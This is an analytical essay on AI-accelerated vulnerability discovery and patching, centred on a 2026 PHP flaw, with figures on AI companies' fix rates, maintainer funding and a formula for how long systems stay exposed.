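Anyone can read PHP's source code, so when its developers publish a fix, an attacker can compare the new version with the old one and see which lines changed. The attacker no longer has to search a huge program for the flaw, and most of the remaining work is developing an exploit. ExploitBench simulates this situation.

The developers can't realistically keep the fix secret, because operators have to install it. They could publish it without saying that it matters for security, but then few people would hurry to update, and a careful attacker might still notice.

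In the first week after the release, attackers knew where the PHP flaws were and had public exploit code to work from, but Shriki and colleagues saw a limited number of attempts, and every one they captured failed. They had found no public exploit that worked from start to finish against arbitrary targets. However, some of Wiz's partners had shown it private exploits that worked against a variety of targets, and Wiz had built its own.

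This difference is some of the best evidence for restricting exploit development. Skilled teams with frontier models had working attacks, while the people trying to break in mostly had code that didn't work. The models may not fully explain the difference, since the teams had known about the flaws for weeks and ordinary server settings stopped some of the attempts. But if better exploit skill had been available to everyone on 21 October, operators would probably have had much less than a week to patch.

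### How many flaws have been fixed

OpenAI said in June that its models were finding flaws faster than defenders could patch them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). The published figures support this, though they count different things.

| Search | Date in 2026 | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, with Mythos Preview | Spring | 271 vulnerabilities | All 271 |
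| Open-source projects, by Anthropic | By November | Nearly 38,000 findings | 217 listed as fixed |
| Linux kernel, by OpenAI | November | 948 flaws with working exploits | Draft patches for all 948 |
| Firefox, with GPT-6 Cyber | By November | 81 high-severity flaws | Many |

Anthropic lists 217 fixes for 38,000 findings, or about 0.6%, but many of those findings may be false alarms or may never have reached a maintainer. A fairer calculation would divide the fixes by the number of real flaws that maintainers know about. By late May, reviewers had confirmed about 1,590 serious-looking findings as real. Even if they have confirmed no more since then, 217 fixes would be only about 14%. The true rate could be higher if maintainers have fixed flaws that Anthropic hasn't listed, but 14% is far below Mozilla's rate.

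OpenAI's Linux figures have a different problem, because a kernel developer has to review each draft patch, and the fix then has to reach the companies that package Linux and the people who run it. OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly, which is encouraging, but 948 patches is a lot to review.

Most of the headline totals, like the Glasswing partners' 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, count discoveries. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI's June list included 34 vulnerabilities in the FreeBSD operating system, ten exploitable flaws in Apple's Safari browser and six in dnsmasq, a small program that many networks depend on. Developers' progress would be easier to judge if they gave four figures for every search: how many findings are real, how many of those the maintainers have received, how many have a released fix, and how many vulnerable systems remain.

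### Paying for repairs

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer to help with this work. Anthropic's $35 million for open-source software comes as credits. These can pay for a model to check reports, write tests and draft patches, which saves maintainers time. They can also pay for more scanning, which gives maintainers more reports to read.

$35 million would buy about 27,500 validated flaws with draft patches at the per-flaw cost of OpenAI's Linux run. The same sum in cash would employ 175 experienced developers for a year at $200,000 each. PHP would probably have benefited more from the developers. The PHP Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked full time on the October flaws.

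Patch the Planet provides people as well as models. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* page says that each project begins in consultation with the maintainer, and that security engineers review findings before passing them on and help to write and test patches. The security firm Trail of Bits committed its entire research organisation to the first round. This help is closer to what overloaded maintainers need, but it is hard to provide for thousands of projects at once.

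Curl's developers needed a month's break from reports, but the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes a much better mood among the volunteers who maintain PHP add-ons and tools. All the maintainers who had got in touch offered to check the AI-generated findings themselves, and the engineer who wrote the account had received only one negative reaction. The engineer mostly supplied ways to reproduce each problem and let the maintainers decide whether it was a security flaw and when to disclose it, which is much easier to deal with than a list of unverified claims.

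Even well-prepared reports take up maintainers' free time. In August, the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) suggested that people who can't look at a report immediately reply, "I maintain this project in my spare time." They could also ask for up to two weeks to make a first assessment, if they were sure they could meet that deadline. Two weeks is reasonable for a volunteer, but it can use up a substantial part of a head start of only a few months.

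### How much a six-month head start buys

A simple calculation shows how the delays add up. Suppose defenders have a head start of six months and spend two of them finding and fixing flaws. That leaves four months for people to install the fixes. If the share of systems without the fix halves every two months, it halves twice in that time, and 25% of systems are still exposed when attackers get a comparable model. If it halves every four months, 50% are still exposed. In general,

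share still exposed = (1/2)^((head start − time to find and fix) ÷ halving time).

The same formula gives results for the shorter head starts that some members of Glasswing had before a comparable open-weight model appeared.

| Head start | Time to find and fix | Still exposed if the share halves every two months | Still exposed if it halves every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 25% | 50% |
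| 6 months | 1 month | 18% | 42% |
| 5 months | 2 months | 35% | 59% |
| 3 months | 2 months | 71% | 84% |

With a six-month head start and slow installation, finding and fixing flaws in one month instead of two reduces the share of systems exposed from 50% to 42%. Halving the installation time instead reduces it to 25%. In this example, quicker installation would protect far more systems than faster discovery, which is what AI developers mostly advertise. Quicker installation would also help against flaws that attackers find for themselves.

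The PHP fix took longer to release than the one in the example, but organisations applied it faster. The developers took about 2.3 months from Calif's report to the release, on top of the earlier two years. The number of affected organisations then roughly halved in a week. If that rate continued, almost none would be exposed after four months.

It almost certainly won't continue. People who update in the first week read security news and have someone available to do the work, and few flaws get as much publicity as this one. Suppose instead that the exposed share halves every week for 90% of systems, but only once a year for the other 10%, which are old or forgotten. After four months, about 8% of all systems would still be exposed, nearly all of them from the second group. A longer head start would help those systems very little.

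The calculation also assumes that attackers can do nothing until they have a comparable model, but they can study a fix on the day it appears. If the fix reveals a flaw they can exploit without such a model, the head start ends when the fix is released, and operators have days rather than four months to install it.

### Who gets protected in time

Premise 5 is true of organisations like Mozilla that control both their software and its updates. PHP's developers controlled only the release, and even that nearly went wrong. For the thousands of smaller projects in Anthropic's scans, the premise looks false so far, because most of the findings have no listed fix to install.

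Some small organisations did better in October than their size would suggest because other companies protected their systems. A shop whose hosting company updates its servers may have been safe before the owner had heard of the flaws. Companies like Cloudflare could also block attacks on sites that hadn't updated yet. Organisations without such a provider, and with nobody on staff to notice the announcement, are much more likely to stay exposed for months. Access to a restricted model wouldn't change that unless it went to their suppliers, who might be able to use it to help.

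Old equipment is harder to protect. When Wiz began counting, 8.3% of the vulnerable machines it could see ran PHP 7.3 or earlier, for which there was no official fix. Five days later the share was 5.7%, so their owners were apparently reacting at least as quickly as everyone else, presumably by upgrading or disconnecting the machines. But a water company can't shut down the controls for its pumps for a day, as a town council can with its website, and it may have to wait years for the manufacturer to replace them.

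Unpaid maintainers are the least protected from the effects of faster flaw discovery. PHP had a foundation, newly hired security staff, free help from several security firms and two AI companies' models, and its developers were still exhausted by the end. The maintainer of a smaller project might have to assess the same kind of flaw, choose between the same unattractive fixes and coordinate the release alone, after work. AI developers could reduce that burden by sending fewer reports, including a tested patch with each, and paying maintainers to review them.
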